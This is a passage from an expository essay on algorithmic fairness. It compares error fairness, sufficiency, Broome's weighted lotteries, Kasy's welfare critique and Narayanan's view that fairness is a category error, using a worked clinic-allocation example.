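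The follow-up reserves "justice" for the allocation and "fairness" for the predictions. It proposes *error fairness*, which requires prediction errors to be unrelated to any characteristic of a person, protected or not. A probation panel that systematically overestimated the risk posed by left-handed people would treat them unfairly, even though handedness is not a protected attribute. Kuppler and colleagues acknowledge that perfect error fairness may be impossible and suggest measuring violations with a regression of the errors on people's features.

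Calibrated predictions can pass this regression test and still be much less informative about one group. The clinic assigns a 40% risk to flagged people in B, and 40% of them are ill, so its errors for them average zero. If its other risk estimates are also calibrated, the predictions pass the test, although the clinic knows far more about A. Mutual information, an alternative measure in the same paper, could detect the difference because it depends on more than averages.

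### Who bears the mistakes

Theories of justice usually specify what individuals should receive, while the group criteria compare averages. Hertweck and colleagues connect the two by asking whether the remaining departures from an ideal fall more heavily on one group, as in the example of the six wages.

An auditor needs to measure both how far the results are from the ideal and which groups the errors harm. If a teacher gives a C to every member of one small group when all the students deserve a B, most grades are right and the results are close to the ideal, but every mistake harms the same group. A bank clerk who tosses a coin for each loan treats all groups alike but ignores whether anybody can repay.

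The right comparison between groups depends on the ideal. If everyone should have at least five units of food, the auditor should compare the share of each group that reaches that minimum, because group averages can be badly misleading. Suppose 95 of 100 people in one group have 5.1 units each and the other five have none. The average is 4.8, below the minimum. In another group, 95 people have 4.9 units each and five have ten, which gives an average of 5.2. The second group has the higher average, but 95% of its members have too little.

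This approach gives the clinic a reason to choose one criterion over another. If the ideal is that every ill person sees a doctor, each ill person who doesn't is a departure from it, and equal opportunity spreads these departures evenly across groups. If the ideal is that everyone has the same chance of an appointment regardless of health, the matching criterion is demographic parity.

But the clinic must still decide how much weight to give evenness. Equal opportunity leaves 29.33 ill people unseen on average, while proportional fairness leaves 28 unseen but divides them less evenly. Hertweck and colleagues call this balance a moral question. One option, which they trace to John Rawls, is to rule out every distribution that is unfair between groups and then choose the best of the rest. Under this option, requiring equal opportunity for the clinic's rarest illness, where only 0.2% of appointments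 in B reach an ill person, would reduce the number of ill patients seen from 16 to 0.08. Hertweck and colleagues also allow a minimum standard for each group instead of equality, which would avoid levelling down.

### Claims and lotteries

In Frankfurt's example, sufficiency requires saving eight people but does not determine which eight. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply the philosopher John Broome's 1990 theory of fairness to such cases. In this theory, a person has a *claim* to a good if fairness requires that she receive it, and need, merit or desert can each create a claim. Fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

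A claim differs from both a benefit and a right. A patient's claim to a kidney can lose to another patient's claim, but it still counts. If the patient had a right to the kidney, the hospital would have to provide it. A hospital that only maximises total benefit has nothing more to explain to the patient who does not get the kidney. When the good is divisible, the allocator can give each person a share in proportion to their claim. The 1984 fairness index can be used this way by dividing each network customer's share by their "right" to the resource.

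A kidney can't be divided, so if two patients have equal claims to one, giving it to either satisfies one claim completely and the other not at all. A lottery gives both patients an equal chance, which Broome calls a "surrogate satisfaction" of their claims. He extends this to unequal claims, because it would be odd if fairness required equal chances for equal claims but no chance for a claim only slightly weaker. With claims of 0.6 and 0.4, the patients would have chances of 60% and 40%.

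When there are several places to fill, Jain and colleagues suggest drawing one person at a time, with each remaining person's chance equal to their claim divided by the total of the remaining claims. Their formal definition of fairness is looser, requiring only that stronger claims have better chances and that every claim have some chance. A lottery with chances of 99.9% and 0.1% would satisfy it, even if the two claims were almost equal.

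Machine learning adds further reasons to randomise. Predictions of people's claims are uncertain, and a fixed cutoff ignores this uncertainty. In a standard census dataset, 95% of people have features that occur among both high and low earners, so no model can reliably separate them. Equally accurate models can also disagree about the same person, and it seems unfair for someone's prospects to depend on which model an employer happened to choose.

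Repeated decisions make this worse. Suppose ten employers each interview 20 of the same 100 applicants. If all ten use the same ranking, 80 applicants never get an interview. If each employer instead draws lots independently, an applicant's chance of ten rejections is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the same 200 interviews leave out only about 11 people on average. Jain and colleagues report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same hiring-software vendor, so such exclusion is a realistic concern.

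The clinic shows what a weighted lottery can cost. Suppose it treats each person's probability of illness as the strength of their claim. These probabilities add up to 40, and there are 20 appointments, so each person's chance is half their probability of illness:

| | People | Chance of an appointment | Appointments | Ill patients seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, A | 20 | 40% | 8 | 6.4 |
| Flagged, B | 40 | 20% | 8 | 3.2 |
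| Not flagged, A | 80 | 2.5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Not flagged, B | 60 | 3.3% | 2 | 0.13 |

The lottery gives everyone a chance, including the eight ill people whom the test missed, and each group gets ten appointments. But the clinic sees 9.83 ill patients on average, compared with 12 if it keeps the same split and reserves every appointment for flagged people. The lottery also does not correct the information gap. An ill person has a 32.5% chance of an appointment in A and a 16.7% chance in B.

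It is also doubtful that a probability of illness is a claim. Someone with a 5% risk either is ill and has a claim as strong as any other ill person's, or is healthy and has none. The clinic doesn't know which, but that doesn't give the person a weak claim. This is an objection to the weighted lottery in the table, but not to Broome's theory, which concerns people's actual claims.

A different objection is that nobody can measure how strong claims are. Jain and colleagues answer that every way of allocating resources has this problem, including maximising utility. They also argue that many forms of randomisation barely reduce accuracy. According to MIT News, this doesn't mean that models should randomise all their decisions to the same degree. The case for a lottery is strongest when the available information can't distinguish between people. Drawing lots among the flagged people within each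 group would reach as many ill patients, on average, as any other way of choosing between them.

### Fairness and the decision maker's interests

A claim to a job may rest on merit, which employers often measure by what a worker adds to profit. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness adopt this measure and therefore serve the decision maker's interests, not those of disadvantaged groups. In one of his examples, a company's algorithm denies promotions to two Black employees because it predicts that they will have children or elderly relatives to look after. An economist concludes that the algorithm is unbiased because it maximises profit. In another example, a university sets different cutoffs to admit more students from underrepresented minorities, and an auditor calls this biased.

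To support the argument, Kasy proves that an employer who can predict productivity almost perfectly and hires everyone who is worth the wage will almost satisfy equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Suppose the qualified members of each of two groups make up a quarter of all applicants. An employer who misjudges only 2% of applicants can reject at most 8% of the qualified members of either group, so the true positive rates can differ by at most eight percentage points. An employer who makes no mistakes would satisfy all three criteria, even if past injustice had left one group with far fewer qualified members.

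Demographic parity is an exception because it does not refer to merit. Kasy still considers it inadequate, since it does not address inequality within groups or differences in what people gain from being selected. If one group starts one unit of welfare behind and selection adds one unit to anyone's welfare, equal selection rates leave that group one unit behind.

Kasy would instead evaluate a decision rule by its effect on the distribution of welfare, giving more weight to people who are worse off. One of his formulas averages a function of welfare that flattens as welfare rises. Alpha-fairness has this form whenever alpha is above zero, so his alternative to machine learning's usual criteria is close to the objectives network engineers already use.

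The best reply is that his proof covers a special case. It requires nearly perfect predictions and enough places for everyone who qualifies, and the clinic has neither. Even if the clinic knew exactly who was ill, it could give all 20 appointments to A without reducing the total number of ill patients seen, and this would violate equal opportunity. The clinic's label also records a patient's need, not the clinic's profit, so equal opportunity protects the patients' interests.

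Measuring bias can also reveal why people are worse off. Kasy cites research by Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that used healthcare costs to estimate medical need and so gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally ill white patients. He accepts that bias matters as one cause of unequal welfare. But measuring bias does not help the two employees who were denied promotion, because an audit of errors finds nothing wrong when merit means profit and the predictions are correct.

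### Whether an algorithm can be fair

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) goes further and argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including its officials, procedures and social setting, and that treating it as a statistical property of an algorithm is effectively a category error. Narayanan co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and says the work gradually disillusioned him.

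Narayanan's main example is COMPAS. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in the tool's risk scores, people could still object that the state should not detain anyone for a crime they have not committed, or that defendants can't understand and challenge their scores. Equal error rates also would not answer an objection based on a survey by Stevenson and Mayson, which Narayanan cites. They asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing tool can identify such people.

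Hiring software raises a similar problem. Journalists found that one video-interview tool scored a candidate much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background. If such a tool produces nearly random scores, it may treat every race and sex alike, but it would still make people perform for a machine that can't judge whether they would be good at the job.

Even when a score is useful, its effect depends on the people who use it. After Kentucky introduced risk assessments for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants, although both groups saw similar increases in release within the same county. The overall difference arose mainly because judges in predominantly white rural counties changed their practices more than judges in racially mixed urban areas, which an audit of the scores alone would not have shown.

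Narayanan also questions the assumption that capacity is fixed, since money spent on prediction could pay for more places. At the clinic under equal opportunity, making the test as good for B as for A would raise the number of ill patients seen from 10.67 to 16. Ten extra appointments with the existing test would achieve the same increase, and which option is cheaper is a separate question from whether the algorithm is fair.

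Narayanan also does not think researchers can settle how much inequality an organisation should correct. Amazon used cost and efficiency to choose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery. According to a 2016 investigation, the share of Black residents who lived in these areas was less than half the share of white residents who did. Segregation and unequal incomes probably contributed to the gap. Narayanan considers Amazon's approach unjust but thinks the public must decide how far a company should go to remedy past injustice.

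The best reply to Narayanan's criticism begins with his own concessions. Amazon abandoned a résumé screener after finding that it was biased against women, and British police changed a risk tool over concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer areas. Narayanan credits campaigners for algorithmic fairness with helping to bring about such changes, though he thinks these successes are rare. His textbook treats fairness metrics as diagnostics that can reveal discrimination in the wider system, not as constraints to satisfy. That role is compatible with his criticism, since one part of a system can cause an injustice without being the whole system.

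The kidney waiting list supports both sides. Examining the equation used to estimate kidney function was worthwhile because its race adjustment had delayed treatment for Black patients. But banning the adjustment had little immediate effect, and hospitals also had to correct the waiting times in their records.
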